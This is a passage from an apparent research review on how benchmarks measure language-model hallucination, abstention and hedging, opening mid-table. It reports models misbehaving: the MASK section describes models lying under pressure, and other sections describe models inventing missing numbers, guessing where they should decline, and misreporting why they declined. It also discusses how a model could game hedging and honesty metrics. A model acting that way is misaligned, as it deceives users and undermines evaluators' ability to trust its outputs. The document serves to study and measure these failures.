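|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | 0 |
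| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 81 | 49 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 48 | 31 | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | −6 |
| Always decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower net score, because it guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a program that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and come fourth. The model that declined most often did so on 58% of the questions, and the next on 35%. The researchers suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for a wrong answer, which would raise the score of every model that sometimes guesses wrong and leave a program that always declines at zero.

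Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published with the first version, which developers could have used in training. It also corrected ambiguous or mistaken questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version because the easy questions are gone, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The firm also published a new sample of questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, so outsiders can estimate a model's overall score from the public sample alone.

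Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort as the leader, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The page's summary does not give its hallucination rate, but the other two figures determine it:

wrong answers = 79% − 67% = 12%

replies that were not correct = 100% − 79% = 21%

hallucination rate = 12 / 21 ≈ 57%

Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%. On 3,000 questions, Fable would give about 2,370 correct answers and 360 wrong ones, and the other 270 replies would be refusals or partial answers.

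Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have hallucination rates of only 4%. They look far more honest than Fable by that measure, but they must also know less or decline more often. Fable holds the top three net scores, at three effort settings, and the lowest of these is 64. Neither Gemini model can therefore score above 64, which with a 4% hallucination rate limits its accuracy to about 66%. Out of 100 questions, either Gemini model would get at most 66 right and one or two wrong, while Fable would get 79 right and 12 wrong. People who check every answer anyway would probably prefer Fable, but those who can't check might well prefer a Gemini model.

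Users also get wrong answers from Fable less often than its 57% rate might suggest. About 13% of the answers it gives are wrong, excluding partial answers. The 57% rate is high because Fable fails on few questions, so 12 wrong answers in 100 make up most of its failures.

Very small models can also have low hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. If such a model answered 5% of the questions correctly, a hallucination rate of 8% would mean that it answered 7.6% of them incorrectly. Its net score would be about −3, below that of the program that always declines. Its hallucination rate would be low because it declined nearly every question, and more than half of the answers it did give would be wrong.

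The most convincing improvement is a lower hallucination rate with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported one in September, on the earlier version of the test. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

AbstentionBench, unlike AA-Omniscience, contains many questions that every model ought to decline. Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta shortlisted 82 datasets, kept those in which some questions should be declined, and added mathematics and science problems with missing information. The benchmark has 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. They sort the questions that should be declined into six overlapping scenarios: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the answer may be out of date, the matter is subjective, the context lacks a key detail, or the user's intention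 is unclear.

The tests covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. Recall was close to perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Missing context, false premises and subjective questions were difficult even for the best model. Size hardly helped, and Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall, although larger models usually know more facts.

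The best-known result comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they had started from. Abstention was 24% worse on average after the reasoning training. It was worse even on mathematics, where the training had made the models more accurate. One of the reasoning models, s1.1, would invent the missing number in an incomplete problem and then solve it.

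Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens did not fix this. Its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed level on one set of incomplete problems and fell on another. Expressions of doubt often appeared in the written reasoning but not in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar pattern: reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

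Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that abstention gets worse because reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards only correct final answers, as right-or-wrong tests do. They found some support for this in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. In most scenarios, abstention improved while the model learned from examples and from people's preferences, then got worse when it learned from rewards for answers that a program could check.

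The finding does not necessarily apply to all reasoning models. The two in the main comparison date from early 2025, and results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of effort were mixed. In a later experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues found opposite effects in two model families. GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often with reasoning on, especially when the question was about an obscure real item, while DeepSeek's models showed the reverse. Reasoning can evidently help a model detect a gap in its knowledge, but whether it does may depend on what the model's training rewarded.

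Kirichenko and colleagues found that both ordinary and reasoning models declined more often, with little loss of precision, when a prompt described the situations in which they should not answer. They doubt that this repairs the underlying weakness. Still, it means that part of the measured failure came from models that could recognise a bad question but didn't decline without being told when to.

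### Long answers and follow-up questions

Single questions with short answers are convenient for testing abstention, but people also ask for explanations and follow up. HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model plays the user and asks two further questions based on the conversation so far. The tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming.

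In those three subjects, Fan and colleagues take up to five claims from each reply and check them against the full text of the cited sources. A claim fails if its source does not exist or does not support it. Their hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. Artificial Analysis uses the same name for a different quantity. For programming, Fan and colleagues measure the share of replies that contain at least one invented package, function or installation command.

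| Model | Hallucination rate without web search (%) | Hallucination rate with web search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Opus invented far fewer sources when it could search the web. On research questions, the share of its claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked proper support in the sources it cited. A reader who only checks that a cited paper exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

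Hallucination rates changed as conversations went on, which a single-turn test would miss. They rose in the three subjects with citations. The models' input included their own earlier replies, and about 4% to 20% of the false references in a first reply appeared again later. Rates fell in programming, probably because those conversations narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function, which left fewer opportunities to hallucinate.

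HalluHard leaves refusals out of its count, so it gives no credit for declining. A model that made one correct claim and declined everything else would have a failure rate of zero. Fan and colleagues limit this problem by sampling the same number of claims from each reply where they can, and in one comparison they report how many claims they found. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 made 1,267 checkable claims about legal cases, and 46.4% of them failed. At the highest reasoning effort it made 1,477 and 25.7% failed, so the lower rate in this case did not come from making fewer claims.

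### When the prompt produces the refusal

A model can also decline to answer because of how the question is asked. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, asked three commercial models whether the conclusions of logic problems were true or false, then repeated the questions with "Unknown" as a third option. Every problem had a definite answer, so "Unknown" was never right.

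The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4 nano was affected most. On the harder of two problem sets, its accuracy dropped from 61.9% to 23.2%, and it picked "Unknown" for more than two thirds of the questions.

The researchers next replaced "Unknown" with random words. The models chose "Cerulean" or "Triangular" almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". In one reply, a model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". So a spare option was enough to produce refusals, whatever it was called.

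Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option from the questions that the models had declined. The models answered about 66% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers also asked the models why they had declined. In at least 94.6% of cases, the models described the question as impossible to answer. A user who believed that explanation would look for a missing premise, even though the question already contained the premises needed to answer it.

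The result is weaker than it may seem, because guessing alone would produce some correct answers. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and flips a coin for the rest, it gets *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 right. If it gets 66% right, *k* is 0.32. On that assumption, the models knew about a third of the answers they withheld and guessed the others, so much of their abstention may have reflected real doubt. They also chose the extra option, "Unknown", far more often on a separate group of problems where it was the right answer, so they were not picking it blindly.

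The experiment also shows that the choice of measure can determine whether the models appear to improve. Averaged over the three models and two sets of problems, the original replies were about 79% right and 21% wrong. With the extra option, they were about 59.5% right, 6% wrong and 34.5% "Unknown". By Artificial Analysis' formula, the hallucination rate fell from 100% to about 15%, a large improvement. But the net score got worse, falling from about 59 to 54, because the share of right answers fell by more than the share of wrong ones.

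Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option in multiple-choice questions made little difference, and no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time on any set. The effect was also weaker in larger models. In Google's Gemma family, the extra refusals came mainly from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and they had largely disappeared in the versions with 26 and 31 billion parameters. The three commercial models are all from their developers' lighter ranges, so the largest current models may be less affected.

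An abstention rate, like a calibration error, depends on both the model and the prompt. AA-Omniscience includes a statement in every model's prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. AbstentionBench omits any such statement in its main results. A model could therefore abstain often on one benchmark and rarely on the other without any change in what it knows.

### What counts as an abstention

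"I don't know" is easy to recognise as declining to answer, but many replies are harder to classify. Each of the three tests uses a language model to classify replies, and each gives it different written instructions. The table applies each set of instructions to four replies about the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Some entries are judgement calls, because the instructions don't cover every case.

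| Reply | AA-Omniscience | AbstentionBench | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error | Incorrect | Answer | Hallucination |
| "I'm not sure, but it may have been...", then a wrong title | Incorrect or not attempted | Abstention | Left out |
| "I don't know the title" | Not attempted | Abstention | Left out |
| The right title buried in hedges | Probably correct | Probably an abstention | Left out |

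AbstentionBench has the broadest definition of abstention. It includes any reply that expresses uncertainty, adds caveats, points out a flaw in the question or answers only part of it. This suits questions with no good answer, where any of these would help the user. But on an answerable question, a correct but cautious reply may count as a needless refusal.

The grader for AA-Omniscience is supposed to mark a reply as "not attempted" only if the model refuses, leaves out the answer, asks for more context or states that it does not know. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model is asked who first proposed a thought experiment in philosophy, and replies that it is not aware of the answer but that it could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the grade is "not attempted", so the reply gets no points. It would presumably get the same grade if both names were wrong,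 so a model can add guesses to an admission of ignorance at no risk.

HalluHard does not count hedged statements as hallucinations. The model that extracts claims is instructed to skip expressions of uncertainty, and the judge treats any that remain as abstentions. A model being tested could therefore lower its hallucination rate by hedging its weakest claims, which may be what users want. It could also lower the rate by hedging at random, and the rate would not distinguish between the two.

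Partial answers get even less consistent treatment. One AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct. A partially correct answer neither adds nor subtracts points, but it is included in the denominator of the hallucination rate, so it lowers that rate just as a refusal would. But "1.5" is incorrect when the answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, because version numbers must match exactly. HalluHard counts a claim as a hallucination if its source supports it only in part.

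The graders also make mistakes. AbstentionBench's grader agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two models may be due to grading errors. HalluHard's grader agreed with people on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The two people who labelled the claims agreed with each other on only 92.5%, so some of the disagreement arises because some claims are hard to judge.

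AA-Omniscience has no grade for hedged answers, so even a perfect grader could not give credit for a hedge. With or without "probably", the correct answer "24.8" would presumably earn a full point and the wrong answer "28" would lose one.

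## Measuring whether hedging fits the model's doubt and the situation

To score a hedge such as "probably", a tester has to know how much doubt the word conveys to a reader. Some researchers compare that doubt with whether the answer is true, as in a calibration test. Others compare it with the model's own doubt, or with what an expert would want a reply to include in that situation. The same hedge can score well on one comparison and badly on another.

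### Turning words into numbers

The simplest method is a fixed table. Eikema and colleagues based theirs on a 2022 meta-analysis, by Vogel and colleagues, of how people interpret such words. These are five of its nine entries:

| Hedge | Confidence it conveys |
|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20–30% |
| Possible | 40–55% |
| Likely | 55–70% |
| Very likely | 80–90% |
| Certain | 90–100% |

A table misses any hedge that isn't in it, such as "if memory serves" or "from what I gather". *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses a language model as the judge instead. The judge scores the decisiveness of each claim, defined as the probability a reader would give the claim from the reply alone. When tested on 100 answers rewritten to include common hedges, its scores generally agreed with a survey of how people read those hedges.

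*MetaFaith* later tested the same scoring method on 300 rewritten answers, with less favourable results. The scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation rose to 0.67 with a different judge prompt and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. Scores for hedging therefore depend on the judge as well as on the model under test.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings on a larger scale. Four models wrote answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from high confidence down to a refusal. Online workers then rated 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100, with five workers per sentence. The researchers threw out a worker's whole survey if the worker's ratings of five check sentences were far from the experts' ratings.

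They then selected the workers who had consistently followed the instruction to give refusals a zero. For each level of confidence, they averaged these workers' ratings and kept only ratings within one standard deviation of that average. Finally, they dropped every sentence with fewer than three ratings left. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings and 1,622 of the 10,000 sentences. Some of the discarded ratings were plainly careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal. But the rule also removes honest disagreement, so the remaining averages describe sentences that readers interpret in roughly the same way.

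Tao and colleagues used human ratings to train a small language model that predicts the average rating of a sentence. Its typical error was about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 with the 2024 judge's instructions and about 14 for GPT-5 with a simpler prompt. The small model runs in about a second at almost no cost, while a round of judging with GPT-5 took over ten minutes and cost up to $3. Part of the small model's advantage in accuracy presumably comes from training on ratings that had passed the same filter as the test ratings.

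Once hedging words have been assigned numbers, a tester can calculate their ECE and AUROC, as for stated percentages. Tao and colleagues did this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When the prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge if it was unsure, the ECE of its wording fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.82. The same request barely affected GPT-5, whose AUROC went from 0.50 to 0.53. But GPT-5's stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.72, so it had useful information about its own errors that its wording left out. Claude's gain in AUROC may partly reflect refusals, which the researchers counted as zero confidence for that measure and excluded from the ECE.

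### How far readers disagree

In Eikema and colleagues' table, "likely" means 55–70%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for 66–100%. A model that follows one convention will mislead a reader who is used to the other, even if its probabilities are perfect. Looser phrases are even more ambiguous. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reasonably read "I believe the answer is apple" as 30% or as 70%. If half of readers choose each figure, the average is 50%, which doesn't match how any of them read the phrase.

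In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) represent how much readers differ in the confidence they perceive in a reply, as well as the average. They describe these perceptions with a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the average confidence readers perceive. Its concentration, α + β, is high when readers agree and low when they don't.

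They use this curve to measure how much a reader's expectations would have to change on learning whether the answer was right:

divergence = (α + β) × KL(updated curve ‖ original curve)

The updated curve adds 1 to α if the answer was right, or 1 to β if it was wrong. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A wrong answer gets the worst score if everyone took it as confident. In one comparison, such answers averaged 2.93, while wrong answers that sounded confident on average, but with wide disagreement, scored 0.49. The first group also sounded more confident (81% against 66%), so agreement explains only part of the gap.

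Yeh and colleagues call this quality "faithfulness", although they compare the wording with the truth, not with the model's own doubt. Their readers were three small language models, not people. Each model rated every reply three times, and the spread comes from those nine ratings. The researchers checked the ratings against Tao and colleagues' human data, but those data had already lost most of the disagreement between people, so the check can't establish whether the spread is realistic.

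The same ratings can help fix a badly hedged reply. Yeh and colleagues estimate a model's confidence in an answer, then correct that estimate using other answers marked right or wrong. They look up five hedges that convey about that much confidence, and another model rewrites the reply with them. When the initial estimate came from agreement between samples, this reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% across five models, depending on the question set. The three small models both rated the hedges in the lookup list and judged the rewritten replies, so human readers might notice less improvement.

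### Comparing the words with the model's own doubt

The measures so far score a hedge by whether the answer was right. Yona and colleagues argue instead that a model equally likely to give two contradictory answers should not state one firmly and leave out the other, regardless of which is true. Eikema and colleagues similarly say that the correctness of a model's answers depends on training, while hedging should show how settled those answers are.

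Yona and colleagues turned this idea of faithful uncertainty into a formula:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

The average covers the claims in a reply. The judge rates the decisiveness of each claim from 0 to 1. To estimate the model's confidence in a claim, the researchers ask the question 20 more times and subtract from 1 the share of answers that contradict the claim.

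Suppose a model replies that the title of Kalai's dissertation "may have been" the wrong title given earlier, and a reader would take that to mean a 50% chance, which is a decisiveness of 0.5. If 12 of the 20 repeated answers contradict that title, the model's confidence is 0.4 and the reply scores 1 − |0.5 − 0.4| = 0.9. Without the hedge, the reply has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.4. The title is wrong in both replies, but that doesn't affect the score.

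A simple average over many replies would favour models with high confidence. A model that never hedges gets an average equal to its average confidence, so it could score 0.9 just by being consistent. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the replies into ten bins by confidence, average the scores within each bin, and average the ten results. If every bin contains replies, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5, which they treat as the baseline.

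That baseline is too low for models that hedge. Suppose a model adds "possibly" to every answer and readers take it as 50% confidence. Its wording will be 25 points away from its actual confidence on average, so it will score about 0.75 even though the wording doesn't show which answers are more doubtful. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may mean that a model's hedging has started to match its confidence, or only that it now hedges every answer. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence helps distinguish these cases.

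The table shows results from Yona and colleagues, *MetaFaith*, and Eikema and colleagues, in that order. The last column gives the best results from *MetaFaith*'s special prompts and from Eikema and colleagues' extra training.

| Models tested | Ordinary prompt | Simple request to hedge | Special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five GPT and Gemini models | 0.52–0.57 | 0.51–0.70 | – |
| 16 models, average of ten datasets | 0.36–0.54 | 0.50–0.62 | Up to 0.75 on one dataset |
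| Three small open models | 0.52–0.53 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.71–0.79 |

With an ordinary prompt, none of the five models in the 2024 tests hedged, even when their answers to the same question conflicted. They did hedge when asked to, but their hedging correlated only weakly with their confidence, even in two of the best cases. They hedged some answers they would have given again if asked repeatedly, and firmly stated some they would have changed.

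The special prompts in *MetaFaith* describe the model as having a keen sense of its own confidence and give examples of hedges. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple request and 0.75 with these prompts. Prompts with the examples but without the description reached 0.69, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on it. People preferred replies from the full prompts to those from a simple request 83% of the time. However, a model that said "possibly" in every answer could score at least as high on PopQA.

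Eikema and colleagues trained models on their own sampled answers, adding a hedge to each answer based on how many of the other samples agreed with it. Two of the three models scored above 0.75. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.78 and did almost as well on two sets of questions it had not trained on. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The researchers used the same table of hedges for training and scoring, so the results show that the models learned that convention, but not how readers with other conventions would understand the hedges.

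Faithfulness and calibration are largely separate. For nine of the 16 models in *MetaFaith*, the correlation across datasets between faithfulness and ECE was weaker than 0.25. Where the correlation was strongest, better faithfulness went with worse calibration. Two techniques designed to match confidence to accuracy reduced GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. A good calibration score is therefore no evidence that a model's hedges reflect its own doubt, and a combined score that left out hedging would not measure whether they do.

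### Whether repeated answers reveal a belief

This measure uses agreement between samples as a proxy for what a model believes, but a model may repeat a phrase because it was common in the training text, or vary its answers because of the sampling settings. The result also depends on how the answers are collected. Eikema and colleagues draw answers at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. *MetaFaith* uses beam search, which collects the 20 most probable answers it can find, so an answer the model would rarely give can count as much as one it would give half the time. *MetaFaith* also tried other ways of estimating the model's uncertainty and rejected them because they matched the wording poorly. That is a questionable reason, since the test was meant to find out whether the wording matched the uncertainty.

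Defenders of the measure can reply that users need to know whether the next person to ask will get a different answer, and that repeated sampling measures this directly. Yona and colleagues add that the formula would work with any other estimate of confidence, including one from the model's internal representations. This reply is convincing for short factual questions asked neutrally, but weaker when something in the prompt pushes every sample toward the same answer, because a model could then repeat a falsehood 20 times, state it firmly each time, and get a perfect score.

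Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark for that situation. It has 1,500 examples, each about a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test has three steps:

1. The tester gives the model a prompt, written by a person, that creates a reason to misstate the fact. For example, the model may have to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
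2. In separate conversations, the tester asks about the fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no facts there are two more questions about related details. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. A judge model works out which version of the fact each reply commits to. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

A model that gives the same wrong poverty rate in both settings therefore counts as honest. If its neutral answers conflict, it has no belief to contradict, so the test does not record a lie.

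Ren and colleagues tested 30 models available by early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the leading models they compared was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its statement had been true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time, which is some evidence that the test catches statements the model itself would call false when not under pressure.

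MASK does not test whether a model hedges well. Its honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, and a vague reply under pressure does not count as a lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures imply that in at least 27% of cases it either had no consistent belief to state or neither lied nor stated its belief. A model that answered every awkward question with "opinions differ" would get a perfect honesty score, but its faithfulness would be poor if it gave firm and consistent answers without pressure.

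### When the same doubt needs different words

A hedge can match a model's doubt exactly and still be of little use. When asked who directed a film, one of Eikema and colleagues' trained models replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." By the table of hedges, the model had 20–30% confidence in that name, but the reply tells the user only who probably didn't direct the film. "I don't know, though it may have been Bryan Elsley" would convey about the same doubt more naturally.

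The right hedge also depends on the stakes and the reader. If a model is 70% confident that a restaurant opens on Mondays, "I think so" is enough, but if it is 70% confident that two medicines are safe together, the user needs to know to ask a pharmacist before taking both. A doctor may want the probability, while a patient may mainly want to know what to do next. Agreement between samples is the same in all these cases, so faithfulness alone can't show which reply is better.

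Missing information changes the reply most, and OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) deals with this directly. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging the next reply in each. For example, a criterion might require the reply to mention a particular warning sign. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on how much it matters. A language model decides which criteria a reply meets.

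One of HealthBench's seven themes is responding under uncertainty. For this theme, the physicians distinguished doubt that the user could reduce by giving more information from doubt that would remain whatever the user said. They also included conversations with no real doubt for comparison. The questions below are illustrations, not items from the test.

| Kind of doubt | Example | Good reply | Typical fault |
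|---|---|---|---|
| A question could reduce it | "Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" | Asks about pregnancy, kidney disease and other medicines, or explains how the answer depends on them | A general warning, with no question |
| It will remain | "Will the ringing in my ears go away?" | Says that nobody can be sure, and explains what usually happens | A firm prediction, or questions that can't settle the matter |
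| There is none | "Do antibiotics cure colds?" | "No" | "They may not always be the best option" |

The person asking about ibuprofen needs to supply a fact. The person with ringing ears needs to plan for more than one outcome, and asking them further questions would suggest that a definite answer was available. The model's confidence could be 60% in both cases, so that number alone would not distinguish them.

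Under the physicians' criteria, the right amount of hedging depends on how much doubt medical knowledge and the conversation justify, not on what the tested model knows. If a model gives conflicting answers about antibiotics and colds when asked repeatedly, a hedge honestly reflects its uncertainty and would score well on faithful uncertainty. But under the physicians' criteria it is a fault, because a competent adviser would have no doubt. The model could meet both standards only if it knew more. Until then, a tester who adds the two scores together is rewarding and penalising the same hedge.

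### Needless hedging

Yona and colleagues call a hedge unnecessary if it expresses uncertainty about a claim the model is certain of. Their formula lowers the score as much for an unnecessary hedge as for a missing one. A model scores 0.5 if it would repeat an answer every time but words it as a 50% guess, and also if it would repeat the answer half the time but states it as certain. The first reply wastes the reader's time, while the second may lead them to act on a false statement.

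Keeping the sign of the difference would separate the two mistakes, since decisiveness minus confidence is −0.5 for the needless hedge and +0.5 for the missing one. But these signed differences can average out to near zero if a model makes both mistakes equally often, so a tester would need to report the two kinds separately. One way to measure needless hedging is to count how many claims the model hedges among those in which it has at least 90% confidence. This requires no answer key but depends on the estimate of the model's confidence. Another way is to check for hedging in HealthBench's conversations without real doubt, which requires expert judgement but no repeated samples.

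Both ways miss a model that refuses to answer. Yona and colleagues excluded refusals because a refusal contains no claim to score. Refusals made up 1% of replies to the ordinary prompt but 10% when the prompt asked for hedges. The model may have refused some questions that it would have answered consistently, and this would not lower its faithfulness score. Any report of needless hedging therefore has to include the number of questions the model declined.

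It can also be hard to tell whether a hedge is needless or prudent. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, ran into this problem even though they removed the model's own doubt from the test. They gave nine models a list of 100 probability estimates, as if from a separate forecasting program, and asked them to describe it in words. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the forecast was. The two can differ because a forecaster may base a 20% flood risk on decades of records or on a rough guess.

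The researchers varied the likelihood and the certainty independently, which gave 100 forecasts. They set each forecast in six contexts, including floods, cancer, gambling and restaurant recommendations, and repeated every request ten times at each of ten temperatures. Each model received a calibration score from 0 to 1, which was high if the model used stronger phrases for higher values and used the whole range of phrases.

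GPT-5.4 chose the same words every time for the same input and scored 0.96 on likelihood. On average, its phrases came within 8 percentage points of values from published guidance on such terms. Only two other models, both Qwen models, scored 0.70 or more on likelihood. On certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Most replies used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the numbers. Part of this failure came from how the researchers defined certainty. When they scored the same replies by the variance of the forecast, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

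Giving the models the exact summary figures instead of the list did not raise their scores, so their difficulty was with choosing words, not with arithmetic. GPT-5.4's result on likelihood suggests that a strong model can translate a probability into a suitable phrase, so if such a model hedges its own answers badly, the reason is probably not a lack of vocabulary.

The contexts affected many of the models, but the models did not choose words systematically more or less accurately when the subject was cancer rather than restaurants. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues point out that their score may treat good judgement as an error. A model that never tells a patient that cancer is "virtually certain" loses points for not using the phrase, though a doctor might avoid it too. Their design can't distinguish this restraint from a poor grasp of the numbers.

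### Missing caveats in everyday answers

Chatbots also leave out doubts that have little to do with probability. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They marked the answers for factuality, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility and transparency, which includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations.

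Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Most of the recurring faults were missing qualifications. Chatbots gave outdated figures as current or failed to reflect policy changes. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent from one occasion to another, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer.

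Full Fact did not measure the chatbots' internal confidence or ask for percentages, so the "confidence problem" in the report's subtitle concerns how confident the answers sound to the public. Its consistency test resembles repeated sampling, but over weeks instead of minutes, so a changed answer might reflect doubt about the fact, an update to the chatbot or new material on the web. The 22 questions are also too few to estimate how often chatbots make such mistakes in general.

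They are enough to show a kind of error that the formulas above would miss. A chatbot that firmly stated the English rule in all 20 samples would earn a perfect faithfulness score, but someone in Glasgow would still have the wrong rule. Adding "in England" to the answer would help that person much more than adding "probably".

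## The case for one score derived from the cost of errors

People usually ask a question so they can act on the answer, and doubt matters because it changes what they should do. Supporters of the first view on combining the measures therefore argue that calibration and abstention need no separate weights, since each matters only through the choices people make as a result. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, already puts those choices on one scale, their expected cost.

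### From the cost of an error to a threshold

Someone compiling a bibliography asks a model for the title of Kalai's dissertation. They can print the title it gives or look it up in a library catalogue, which takes ten minutes. Printing the model's title saves ten minutes if it is right, but if it is wrong, they have to publish a correction and end up, say, thirty minutes worse off than if they had looked it up. If ten minutes count as one point, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3, and an abstention scores 0 because they then look the title up.

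Call the cost of a wrong answer *L*, the error penalty. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from using it is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

This is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so the answer is worth using only if

*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*).

A penalty of 3 gives a threshold *t* of 75%, a penalty of 1 gives 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Solving the formula for the penalty gives *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*), so someone who wants to be 99% sure before acting is treating an error as 99 times as bad as a right answer is good.

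Other decisions reduce to the same form. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines Alice deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 unit of well-being if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. She loses at least 1 in the rain whatever she does, so that unit doesn't affect her choice. Without it, she loses 3 by getting wet and 2 by carrying the umbrella needlessly. She should take it if the chance of rain is above 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%. The formula for *t* gives the same figure, because she loses two thirds as much by carrying the umbrella on a dry day as she saves by carrying it in the rain.

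### Three models, three winners

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions, and a tester scores them as right answers minus *L* times wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −60 | −300 |
| B | 45 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 15 | −45 |
| C | 20 | 1 | 79 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 11 |

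Model A has 15 more right answers than B and 30 more wrong ones, so it leads as long as the penalty is below 0.5. B leads from there up to 25/9, or about 2.8, and C leads above that. A is therefore best for people who would act on an answer that is 33% likely to be right, C is best for those who need it to be more than about 74% likely, and B is best for those in between. Once the penalty passes 20, even C scores below zero, so a program that declines every question beats all three.

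Right-or-wrong grading corresponds to the first column of scores, and Artificial Analysis' net score corresponds to the second. If the firm halved its penalty, as Jackson and colleagues suggest it might, A and B would tie at 40. Any single score therefore depends on a choice about how much errors matter, and a tester who publishes only accuracy has chosen a penalty of zero.

Supporters of a single score see its reliance on error costs as an advantage. A hospital can estimate the cost of a wrong dose, a publisher can do the same for a wrong citation, and outsiders can challenge either estimate. It is much harder to say how many points of calibration error are worth one point of coverage.

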